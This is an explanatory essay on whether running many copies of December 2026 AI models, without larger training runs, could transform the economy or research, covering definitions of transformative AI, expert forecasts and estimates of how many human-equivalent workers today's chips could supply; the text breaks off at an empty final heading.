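# Could many copies of today's AI transform the economy or research without larger training runs?

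## What is being asked, and what counts as transformative

Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that take in text, and often images, and produce text, computer code or commands to other software. Companies create them in training runs, which are very large one-off computations, and the largest runs have grown from one generation of models to the next. People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to remake the economy often assume that this growth will continue. But a finished model is software, so its owner can run as many copies as there are chips to run them on. If the largest training runs stopped growing, could increasing numbers of cheap copies of existing models still automate much of the economy, or much of research? Or would that take stronger systems, which only larger runs can produce?

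### Training, inference and copies

A language model is a long calculation whose results depend on billions of internal numbers, called weights. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. A training run begins with pretraining, in which the model processes enormous amounts of text. At each step, the model predicts the next fragment of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Reinforcement learning usually follows. In this phase, the model attempts tasks, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. When the run ends, the weights stop changing and the developer saves them as files.

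Running the finished model is called inference. The chips load the weights, take in a request, compute the next token (a word or a piece of one), add it to the text so far, and repeat. This process doesn't use up or change the weights, so ten thousand banks of chips can load the same files and each work on something different. Each bank can also handle many requests at once. After its chips fetch a portion of the weights from memory, they can apply it to many requests in a single pass, while keeping a separate record of each request's text.

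A copy is one such running instance. Each copy runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, a memory and a plan of work. Two copies of a model have identical weights and differ mostly in the text they work from, which includes instructions, documents and their own earlier output. Running a million copies at once therefore takes chips, memory and electricity, but no new training. By contrast, educating a second human accountant takes about as long as educating the first.

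Several products can run on one set of weights. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two models in the title are the same underlying model with different safeguards against misuse. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports the company's claim that 1,000 Fable agents took 30 hours to rewrite an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. That is 30,000 hours of running time, or more than three years for a single copy working round the clock at the same pace. The demonstration is the developer's own, and the job suits copies unusually well because a proof divides into pieces that software can verify separately.

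### What could still improve if training runs stopped growing

Much could still change after a halt to frontier scaling, the practice of making the largest training runs larger each generation. Engineers could keep rewriting scaffolds and the interfaces that other programs use to call a model. They could also store and reuse computations and get more work out of each data centre, and firms could reorganise around the results. Whether anyone could still change the weights depends on how the halt is defined.

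Suppose a small building firm has an AI bookkeeper that sorts suppliers' invoices into accounts, matches them against the bank statement and drafts the tax return. But when a job runs past the end of the financial year, the AI often puts the income in the wrong year.

The strictest version of the question, *fixed weights*, assumes no further training. The bookkeeper's work still improves for a while. The firm can connect the bookkeeper to the bank's data feed, spell out the year-end rule in its instructions, keep a file of notes on awkward suppliers, and have a second copy check the first one's entries. As chips improve and running costs fall, the bookkeeper can reconcile the accounts every night instead of once a month. Its weakness remains, though. Good instructions will cover the ordinary cases, but in the fifth year the bookkeeper is still as likely as in the first to mishandle an odd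 contract that they don't cover.

Under a *fixed base model*, developers build no new models from scratch but may fine-tune existing ones, which means training them a little further on examples from a particular job. An accounting-software company could gather a hundred thousand entries that human accountants had corrected, and adjust the model's weights until the year-end mistake became rare. The strictness of this condition depends largely on how much computation fine-tuning may use. One possible cap would let each team use a hundredth of the original training computation per year. With a much looser cap, fine-tuning would become hard to distinguish from training a new model.

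The loosest version, *fixed training scale*, allows developers to train entirely new models with better algorithms and data, as long as no run uses more computation than the largest run to date. The company could then replace the bookkeeper with a new model that handles year-end income correctly from the start and perhaps does the audit as well. This stretches the meaning of "today's AI" considerably, because the model being copied does not yet exist.

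A fixed base model permits everything that fixed weights permit, and fixed training scale permits all of that too. The answer is therefore yes on every version of the question if copies could transform the economy with their weights frozen, and no on every version if even the best algorithms would fall short at today's scale. Otherwise, some of the disagreement is only apparent, because an optimist who assumes fixed training scale and a sceptic who assumes fixed weights may both be right. The answer also depends on the period considered. Frozen weights might hold the bookkeeper's firm back very little in one year but a lot over ten. A halt could also sharply slow the growth of AI capability while barely affecting economic growth, because firms would still be catching up with the AI they already had.

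### Grades of transformation

The usual definition of "transformative" comes from Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he used the term for AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He meant the comparison literally. Open Philanthropy later complained that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" had made "industrial revolution" sound like ordinary business change.

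Because this left much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition. Under it, AI qualifies if it meets any one of three tests, none of which requires it to match people at everything. It could be able to do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. It could be able to do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. Or it could drive the transition itself, as sufficiently advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

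In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) divided "transformative" into levels because they thought the single word covered too much. Every level involves change that is irreversible in practice, but the levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is.

| Grade | What changes | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain or sector, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
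| Transformative | Most important aspects of life, with a pervasive rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | The measures of human progress and well-being themselves | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone considered it plausible that AI could reach the lowest grade with no further technical advance, because wider use of the systems of their day could permanently change policing, through surveillance, or warfare, through drone swarms. They also left open whether wide adoption of those systems, which were far weaker than today's, might reach the middle grade. Karnofsky's wording describes the top grade, where the dispute over copies is hardest. No single technology has reached that grade alone; Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone attribute the great revolutions to clusters of technologies. They add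 that AI may itself be a cluster, and that many separate AI services that can together do most economically relevant tasks might have the same effect as one human-level system.

### Three thresholds

"Comparable to the industrial revolution" is hard to check against data, so it helps to have numbers.

The best-developed definition of "transformative" concerns growth in gross world product, the total output of the world economy. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year. Growth has averaged about 3% a year since 1900. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, the post that introduced Davidson's work, compares an economy that doubles every 20 to 30 years with one that doubles every two or three. Ajeya Cotra's draft report, as described by Open Philanthropy, set a slightly lower threshold for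 transformative AI, at roughly 20 to 30% a year.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) requires output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries from a collapse, which could qualify on growth rate alone. For example, if a catastrophe cut world output from 100 to 60 and it recovered to 84 a year later, that 40% growth would not count because output would still be below 130.

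Karnofsky's test sets the threshold for the share of work AI could automate at one half, but that share depends on whether it is measured by jobs or by wages. In an economy of ten workers, six earning 10 each and four earning 40 each, AI that could do only the six low-paid jobs would cover 60% of jobs and about 27% of wages. AI that could do only the four high-paid jobs would cover 40% of jobs and about 73% of wages. Software that can handle a contract but cannot lay bricks is closer to the second case, and it would pass Karnofsky's test because his "and/or" makes either measure sufficient. His test also concerns what AI can do, whereas Davidson's growth figure is an outcome. Models could pass the capability test years before output statistics showed any effect.

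The speed of research has no comparably settled threshold. A tenfold speed-up, or a decade's progress in a year, is a reasonable choice because the growth threshold of 30% is also ten times the normal rate. How to measure such a speed-up is clearer since METR, an independent research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The effect is large but far short of tenfold. The result also covers only one company in one field, measured on that company's own index, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*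 (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

A technology can meet one of these thresholds without meeting another. Electricity and the internal combustion engine both reached Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle grade, yet the world economy grew by only about 3% a year during the century in which they spread.

A simulation by RAND, the American research institute, shows how extensive automation could occur without a comparable rise in growth. It compared a world where AI only assists people with one where AI can replace workers completely. Annual growth was higher in the second world by an average of 3.8 percentage points and a median of 2.6. The second world passes the work threshold by assumption, but its average growth would reach 30% only if the first world were already growing by about 26%. RAND presents its results as an upper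 bound on the economic gains. Davidson is more open to the possibility that AI that substitutes well for labour would restart the accelerating growth of earlier millennia. They disagree about how an economy responds to automation, and more evidence about AI models will not settle that.

AI could also transform research without quickly changing most jobs or economic growth. It might speed up one science tenfold while most people went on doing their old jobs, and growth would stay ordinary until somebody built and sold what the research had produced.

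### Present capability in December 2026

"Today's AI" here means the strongest models that customers can use in December 2026 and the scaffolds available for them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, and Mythos 5.2 for verified organisations, on 9 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, dated 17 November like the models themselves, presents Astra as the company's new frontier model and Sol as the cheaper one for everyday work. Google's current family is Gemini 4, in versions named Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) also lists Alibaba's Qwen4-Max among the month's releases. Willison (2026) notes in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that Astra and Fable now cost the same, $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, a fifth less than their predecessors. The definition excludes the unreleased models behind much of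 the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic. It will also date quickly, and it makes older evidence a less reliable guide, because a study of what AI could do for office workers in 2024 tested considerably weaker AI.

### Why training scale might stall

Larger runs need more chips, electricity and money, and none of these can multiply forever. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the largest run costs $1 billion and that the cost triples every year. A single run would cost $243 billion after five years and about $2.2 trillion after seven. Investors would have to expect matching returns well before then. Power stations, grid connections and chip factories also take years to build, so a shortage of any of them could delay a run even if somebody was willing to pay for it.

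Developers or governments might also choose to hold back. Anthropic did so briefly in late 2026, when it delayed pretraining its next model from November to January but kept selling its current models (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Its chief executive argues for legislation that would slow AI development, but calls stopping it infeasible and undesirable (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

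If training runs stopped growing, the cause would affect how many copies could run. A shortage of chips or power would limit copies too, since they run on the same kind of hardware as training. If investors lost faith, they might stop paying for data centres of any kind. A deliberate limit on training alone would leave the existing chips in place and free some of them to run copies, so it is the most favourable case for the view that copies are enough.

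## The case for and the case against, premise by premise

The argument that copies of existing models would be enough has five premises:

1. Copies are cheap and numerous.
2. They can do a large share of the tasks that people do for pay.
3. People can manage the copies' errors.
4. Firms will adopt them.
5. The gains add up to a transformation.

All five premises have to be true for the argument to hold. For example, someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole argument only about a 33% chance.

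The argument that copies would not be enough has two premises:

- A. Transformation needs qualitatively stronger systems, able to do things that today's models can't do however many copies run.
- B. Only larger training runs can provide such systems.

### What would make copies enough

Copies are cheap enough if the computation that replaces a day of somebody's work costs well under a day's wages, and numerous enough if there are enough chips to do this for many millions of workers at once. The early evidence on cost is favourable. One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots*, a June 2026 newsletter post by Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school, describes a test by the research institute Epoch. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone for 14 hours, used $251 of tokens and built a software package that would have taken human engineers between 2 and 17 weeks. With a 40-hour week,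 that comes to between 37 cents and $3.14 per hour of human work. But this was a single package, in the field where models are strongest.

Heavy use can still be expensive. Mollick reported in *The Shape of the Thing* (March 2026) that a three-person team at the security-software company StrongDM expected each engineer to spend at least $1,000 a day on tokens.

Karnofsky's threshold of one half gives "a large share" of tasks a definite meaning. To reach it, copies would have to complete tasks from request to usable result in accounting, law, sales and administration as well as programming. Doing the easy two-thirds of every task would help the people in those jobs but wouldn't replace them.

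StrongDM's team went unusually far in handing checking over to AI. Its rules forbid people to write or review code. Coding agents build the product from plans that people write, testing agents try it in a simulated customer environment, and the two groups exchange feedback until the testing agents find nothing more to fix. People look only at the finished product. Errors would be manageable across the economy only if, in other kinds of work, software or another copy could catch the mistakes, the mistakes were harmless, or a person could check a result much faster than produce it. Legal strategies, for example, can't be tested repeatedly in a simulation before a client relies on them, as software can.

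Firms would also have to adopt copies and reorganise around them within the period the question covers. In the March post, Mollick judged that "remarkably little has changed in most organizations". Arvind Narayanan, who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology* with Sayash Kapoor, argued in a July 2026 keynote that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work (text in *What will be left for us to work on?*, AI as Normal Technology, 2026).

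Even widespread use of AI might not be transformative. In *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 interview in Persuasion, the London School of Economics professor said that AI could take over a lot of knowledge work "even if the technology stopped tomorrow". He thought AI was probably as big a revolution as the industrial one, but he expected slower growth than many people in Silicon Valley do, because of what economists call weak links. For example, however many cancer compounds AI invents, each still needs years of clinical trials and a regulator's approval. For the gains to be transformative, steps like these would also have to get faster, or matter less than Garicano thinks.

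### What would make them insufficient

A is true only if a stronger model would remove the obstacle to transformation. Clinical trials are a doubtful example of such an obstacle, since a stronger model might have to wait for them too. Someone who thinks slow institutions are the main obstacle can therefore reject the case for copies without accepting A, because they would expect neither more copies nor better models to transform the economy quickly.

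B is true only if better algorithms, new data and fine-tuning would all fail to supply the missing abilities at today's training scale. One can accept A and reject B. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, came close to this position in 2025 when discussing AI's inability to learn on the job. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, quotes Buterin's view that such limitations last until somebody discovers "a magic trick". Buterin's example was using reinforcement learning to train models to reason step by step before they answer.

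In the version of the question where the weights are fixed, A alone is enough for the answer to be no. If only the scale of training is fixed, B must also be true for the answer to be no.

### The advocates

The boldest forecast came from the Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, a May 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Bricken said that they expected to see white-collar tasks "automated within the next five years", even if AI progress "totally stalls". They argued that firms pay so much in white-collar salaries that it would be worth collecting training data for each task separately, even if the models never became generally intelligent.

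Douglas clarified that "the current suite of algorithms are sufficient to automate white collar work" if developers have enough of the right kind of data. So the two researchers hold the algorithms fixed but let the weights change. When Patel asked what sort of training they meant, Douglas described a range of options, the most extreme being a model that could "pre-train on every screen in America". That would be a new base model, which is possible only under fixed training scale, whereas reinforcement learning on particular jobs could be done with a fixed base model. The claim doesn't support the view that copies of a frozen model would automate white collar work.

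The claim also describes something short of transformation. Douglas worried about a decade in which AI has taken over office work but robots still can't build things, so that people lose their jobs without getting much material abundance. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work that people can, Bricken thought "you do just have to scale and have a bigger model." He therefore accepts something like B for AGI but denies that office work needs AGI. Progress did not stall after May 2025, so nobody can test the forecast directly.

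This reasoning predates the interview. On the forum LessWrong, AM (2022), in *How much white collar work could be automated using existing ML models?*, asked readers to imagine that progress had stopped at GPT-3 and its contemporaries but that firms could still fine-tune them. One reader expected a gain of a few percent over a few years, because so much of the value of office work lies in judgement and in knowing who vouches for it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on the forecast *AI 2027*, thought the effect could be far larger. He wrote that if a million people had earned their living by predicting random internet text, GPT-3 would already have automated their jobs. He suspected that models were mediocre at real jobs mostly because nobody had trained them on a trillion examples of one, and he asked for counterarguments. But most jobs are harder to train for than his example, because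 they lack the unlimited data and automatic score that text prediction has.

Mollick's claim is closer to the fixed-weights case. In One Useful Thing's *The Overhang*, from September 2026, he wrote that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were "already enough for transformative impact in large sections of the economy" and could reliably do weeks of human work "when properly guided and harnessed". One of his examples was a 3D reconstruction of the novelist Umberto Eco's library. Fable worked from videos, photographs and two catalogues, placed about 5,000 identifiable books among 27,000 shelf slots, and marked each one as certain, a guess or unknown. The result is impressive, but such guesses would not be acceptable in a tax return. Mollick also chose the projects himself, knew the material well enough to see mistakes, and judged the results. He says that none of the projects happened on their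 own, so his evidence is for copies working under a skilled person.

He had made similar statements about weaker models. At the end of 2025 he told Knowledge at Wharton that "We could stop with AI development today and have 10 years of disruption". In an earlier remark, which NAB Amplify quotes, he also said ten years and spelled out his assumption that work on the core models stops while people go on connecting them to tools and fitting them into industries. The figure looks more like a rule of thumb than an estimate, since it stayed the same while the models improved. "Disruption" is also a weaker word than "transformation". Large changes in many sectors would reach the lowest of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's grades, and perhaps the middle one, without necessarily bringing growth anywhere near 30%.

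Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in 2025 that models stuck at roughly their current level would still have "a transformational impact", though he conceded that the word has no agreed definition. He expected people to create new ways of working based on what models do well, whereas Patel pictured AI fitting into existing jobs. For example, a model that prepares taxes could split the return into small steps that a person or another AI could verify. Mowshowitz also noted that human employees need years of schooling and training, while almost nobody spends comparable effort on adapting a model to one job. He thought this was sensible while models were improving so fast, but he expected the effort to become worthwhile soon, whether or not progress stalled. A stall would at least remove one reason to wait, because firms could no longer expect a better model a few months later.

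Mowshowitz's argument assumes a fixed base model with generous fine-tuning, and it is largely a hunch. He said he could probably solve Patel's problems with a team behind him, but he had not done so. After Patel interviewed the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in October 2025, Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* again attributed most of AI's difficulty outside coding to missing context and particular weaknesses, such as handling the details of operating a computer, more than to a lack of intelligence.

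OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (January 2026) defines the "capability overhang" as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. Its main figure is that a typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much computing power as a typical user. OpenAI infers that power users can produce more valuable work, but it gives no figures for their output. It also expects AI to enable double-digit growth in gross domestic product, but it doesn't claim that the models of January 2026 could do this if development stopped.

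OpenAI has a commercial interest in the idea, because the proposed remedy is wider access to AI tools and computing power, which OpenAI sells. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, OpenAI's Fidji Simo openly based a product plan on the overhang and predicted that the leading AI company would be the one that turned research into useful products. The gap between what AI can do and how people use it may still be real, and Mollick, who doesn't sell a model, also describes it. But we can't infer from that gap how much of the economy today's AI could transform.

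### The sceptics

Patel rejected his guests' forecast within weeks. *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025), an essay dated 2 June, argued that models can't learn on the job as employees do. If progress stopped that day, Patel expected that "<25% of white collar employment goes away", and he thought more training data would make little difference. He did expect AI to automate many individual tasks. His evidence came partly from his own work. In the essay's full text on Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he says he had spent perhaps a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast and rated the models five out of ten at jobs such as tidying transcripts. Mowshowitz objected that this editing work may be a poor guide to routine office work. He also quotes a reply from a commentator named Rohit that identifies the central question, which is whether transformation needs humanlike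 labour or whether firms could change their workflows enough to profit from the labour that AI already provides.

That June, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with Patel's conclusion and was "skeptical we'd see massive white collar automation without further AI progress". But he disagreed about the reason. He thought that on most useful tasks, something other than the inability to learn on the job held models back. In software engineering, they couldn't match a person given three hours, usually because they were bad at working independently or got confused. Both men were judging the models of mid-2025, and the software example is already out of date, given Epoch's result with Opus 4.7 a year later.

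Neither of them fully accepts B. Patel credits the past decade's progress to training computation that grew more than fourfold each year, and he expects the yearly chance of AGI to fall sharply once that growth ends, around 2030. Yet the ability he considers missing, learning on the job as well as a person does, would come from a new method, and he gave even odds that AI would have it by 2032.

Greenblatt's arithmetic counts against B more directly. He estimated that a human lifetime involves perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations of computation, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, over 3,000 times as many. Runs of that size would produce vastly superhuman AI if an algorithm could learn as much from each example as the best human learners do and needed no more computation than a brain. Nobody has such an algorithm, and Greenblatt expected AI to automate AI research before anyone found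 one.

The numbers and letters in the table refer to the premises at the start of the section.

| Author | Version of the question assumed | Premises affirmed or denied |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2022 | Fixed base model, with extensive fine-tuning | Tentatively affirms that models could do the work (2) |
| Douglas and Bricken, May 2025 | Fixed algorithms with new job data; at most fixed training scale | Affirm 2 for white-collar work; expect full transformation (5) to wait for robots; Bricken affirms B for AGI |
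| Patel, June 2025 | Fixed algorithms, with new data allowed | Denies 2 for most whole jobs; affirms A; accepts B only in part |
| Greenblatt, June 2025 | No further AI progress | Denies 2; affirms A; his arithmetic counts against B |
| Mowshowitz, 2025 | Fixed base model, with generous fine-tuning | Affirms 2 to 5; denies A |
| Mollick, 2025–26 | Fixed weights, with better tools | Affirms 2; affirms 3 where skilled people guide the work; affirms 5 for large parts of the economy; denies A to that extent |
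| OpenAI, January 2026 | None; it assumes continued progress | Affirms 2; treats adoption (4) as the problem to solve |
| Garicano, 2026 | Technology stops; closest to fixed weights | Affirms 2 for many knowledge tasks; expects weak links to limit 5 |

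## How many AI workers today's chips can run

The case for copies begins with the premise that they are cheap and numerous. A single division gives a rough count:

human-equivalent workers = tokens produced per day ÷ tokens needed to match one person's working day

In English, 100 tokens are about 75 words. The formula gives the number of workers whose output the AI could match on tasks it can do, not the number of copies running. Suppose a copy produces 50 tokens a second, 24 hours a day, and matching one person's daily work takes 2.7 million tokens. The copy produces about 4.3 million tokens a day, so it counts as 1.6 workers.

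The number of tokens produced depends on how many chips there are and on their utilisation, the share of their maximum calculating speed that goes into useful work. Utilisation is usually far below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or requests from customers. Data centres use many kinds of chip, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them all into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s because it can perform about 2.3 times as many basic operations per second. These are theoretical speeds, and real performance can differ.

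### Seven million workers at OpenAI

In the Epoch AI article *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) applied the formula to GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time. They estimated the number of tokens per day in two ways.

One estimate starts from the hardware. Based on press reports, it assumes that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, and it assigns 44% of them, or 480,000, to inference. At a utilisation of 5% to 30%, these chips could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 needs about two operations per token for each weight it uses, and the estimate relies on a guess that it uses between 50 billion and 300 billion weights. The chips could therefore produce between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day.

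The other method starts from usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At an assumed 4,000 tokens each, that makes 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter for other companies' software that calls the model directly brings the total to 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion.

As a check, they noted that Google's models reportedly handled about 35 trillion tokens a day. The check is weak because Google's figure is for tokens "processed", which may include text the models read as well as text they wrote. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that when the model Kimi K3 worked on programming tasks, its output made up only 2.5% to 3.6% of all the tokens.

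The number of tokens that match a day of human work is harder to estimate, and Epoch AI again used two methods. The first starts from the speed of human thought, roughly 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day could supply about 80 million workers. The second uses METR's tests, in which GPT-5 typically spent between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. A working day then takes 0.8 million to 8 million tokens, so OpenAI could supply between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimated a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

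The METR conversion requires 3 to 33 times as many tokens per day as the one based on thinking speed, because the latter assumes that a GPT-5 token gets as much done as a token's worth of human thought. In programming, it often gets less done. An engineer who has seen a bug before may recognise it at a glance, with hardly any inner speech, while the model writes out its reasoning, tries a fix, and writes more when the fix fails. In translation, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a translator's thinking time would suggest, so no single conversion can be right for all work. For software, though, METR's figures are better evidence, because they come from tasks that a model was actually given, whereas the figure of 80 million rests on an analogy.

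Some earlier estimates divided the available computation by that of a human brain instead of counting tokens. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day would match about 116,000 brains. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and describes it as "around 500×" smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only 60 to 70 times as large. The factor of 500 may be left over from an earlier draft, since it would fit an estimate of 50 million, and the summary of the article by Denain and colleagues mentions "tens of millions" of workers. The brain calculation also assumes that each worker thinks for 24 hours a day. An eight-hour day gives about 350,000 workers, which reduces the gap to a factor of 20.

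### From one company to the world

OpenAI has grown since. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips in December 2025 and split its computation that year about evenly between inference and research. If half of those chips ran models for customers and nothing else had changed, OpenAI could have supplied about 13 million AI workers.

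Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which 12 million to 16 million were already running. The five leading developers used about 6 million. Much of the rest probably ran smaller companies' models, image generators, and the systems that choose advertisements and posts for social media.

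A common way to convert a number of chips directly into a number of workers is to assume that an H100 does an hour of expert work in half an hour. Running all day, 20 million chips would then do 960 million hours of work, the same as 120 million people working eight hours each. That is about 12% of the world's knowledge workers, assuming there are roughly a billion. Counting only the chips that were running lowers the estimate to between 72 million and 96 million people.

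The half-hour ratio and the round billion both come from *Compute as People*, a post by the blogger caseymilkweed. The post is undated, but it uses the chip stock at the end of 2024 and treats 2025 as the present, so the ratio describes models that are now more than a year old. The ratio is also inferred from prices, and nobody measured how much chip time the work took. In METR's tests, about $80 of model use replaced 13 hours of human labour, or roughly $6 an hour, about half of what Amazon's cloud service charged for an hour on an H100. If an H100-hour really cost $3, the same $6 would have paid for two hours of chip time, and the world's chips would match only 30 million workers. But what customers pay for a model also covers research, salaries and profit, so the work may have taken less chip time than the price suggests.

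The blogger concluded that AI could replace only about 1% of knowledge workers, even if it could do all of their tasks. That estimate compared 4 million chips running around the clock with people who work eight-hour days. Correcting for this difference raises the share to 2.4%, and the fivefold growth in the stock of chips raises it to 12%.

The total of 120 million is an upper bound only in that it assumes every chip sold does this work and nothing else. A more favourable conversion rate would raise it. Epoch's median implies that an hour of human work takes about a fifth of an H100-hour, and at that rate the same chips would do the work of about 290 million people.

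| Chips counted | Conversion | Human-equivalent workers | Share of 1 billion knowledge workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 (480,000) | Speed of human thought | 80 million | 8% |
| OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 (480,000) | METR's software tasks | 2.4–24 million | 0.2–2.4% |
| OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 (480,000) | Epoch's combined median | 7 million | 0.7% |
| All chips sold by end of 2025 (20 million) | Half an H100-hour per hour of work | 120 million | 12% |
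| All chips sold by end of 2025 (20 million) | Epoch's combined median | 290 million | 29% |

Scaling up Epoch's whole interval, not just its median, would give between 17 million and more than 12 billion workers. The best estimate is that AI running on the chips of late 2025 could have matched about 100 million people, give or take a factor of several, on the kinds of work models could already do.

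### What the work costs

AI models are much cheaper than people on tasks the models complete. Epoch AI estimates that an hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 from a software engineer and $1 to $10 from GPT-5. caseymilkweed quotes a comparison on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems, in which an eight-hour run cost about $123 for an AI agent and $1,855 for a human expert. Some of the runs failed, and a buyer pays for those too. But even with five failures for every success, the AI would cost about $740 per success, well under half the human price, excluding the cost of checking the results.

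The cost of AI work depends heavily on the model. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about company data, found that list prices in October 2026 varied more than a hundredfold. A million tokens of input cost between $0.06 and $10, depending on the model, and a million tokens of output cost between $0.40 and $50. The same task cost an average of $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 cents with GLM, a Chinese model. A firm that can use the cheaper model gets about 150 tasks for the price of one, so any single figure for the cost of "an AI worker" leaves out large differences between models.

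### What could raise the number after a stall

If training runs stopped growing, developers could move chips from training to inference. OpenAI could at most double its inference capacity this way, because inference already used about half of its computation in 2025. Epoch AI adds that most of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went into experiments rather than final training runs. Ending the largest runs but continuing the experiments would therefore free only a modest number of chips.

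New chips would matter more. The world's stock tripled in 2025, when buyers added about 13 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI points out that the stock would keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat, and that chips have historically delivered about 30% more computation per dollar each year. If that trend continued, spending stayed at its 2025 level and no chips were retired, the stock would reach about 90 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. At half an H100-hour per hour of work, 83 million would match half of the world's knowledge workers. Spending has kept rising, and Epoch AI wrote in October 2026 that the chips being built could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. Chip supply therefore looks like a temporary limit, provided that investors keep paying for data centres after training stalls.

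The third possibility is cheaper inference, but the evidence on it is easy to misread because a lower price per token doesn't always make a task cheaper. A task's cost is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used, so if the price halves but a new model uses three times as many tokens, the task costs 50% more.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that the price per token for a given level of model capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%). The estimate is based on 21,024 list prices and a capability scale built from benchmark scores. Half of the fall came in two months of 2025, and prices did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. The estimated rate depends on which benchmarks go into the scale, and list prices leave out the discounts that large customers negotiate.

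Zhu could not establish that the cost of completing a task fell, and the revision withdraws a result reported in the first version. Three ways of calculating the trend gave two rises and one fall, none distinguishable from no change. The problem is that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had counted each model's tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to assume the same count for every earlier month. The paper therefore doesn't establish whether tasks became cheaper.

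Others report much steeper falls. Epoch AI estimates that the price of AI falls by a factor of 13 a year. Zhu also cites *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which puts the yearly fall at a factor of five to ten for a given level of benchmark performance. Epoch tracks the lowest price for a given level of performance, whereas Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. Zhu's data on completed tasks include only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch's estimate, so they can't confirm or refute it.

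In Zhu's data, the whole price decline came from new models that were more capable than their predecessors but sold at similar prices. GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, accounted for 43% of the drop in September 2025. Models already on sale became only about 7% cheaper per year. With fixed weights there would be no new models, so 7% is a better guide than 40%, let alone a factor of 13. The cost of running a model may have fallen faster than its price, since sellers don't have to pass on their savings. If only training scale were fixed, developers could keep training small models to do what large ones used to do, and the steeper falls might continue. *Compute as People* includes an optimistic forecast in which AI can match all knowledge workers by 2027, but this assumes that inference costs fall at least tenfold every year, so it depends on developers continuing to train new models.

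### What could lower it

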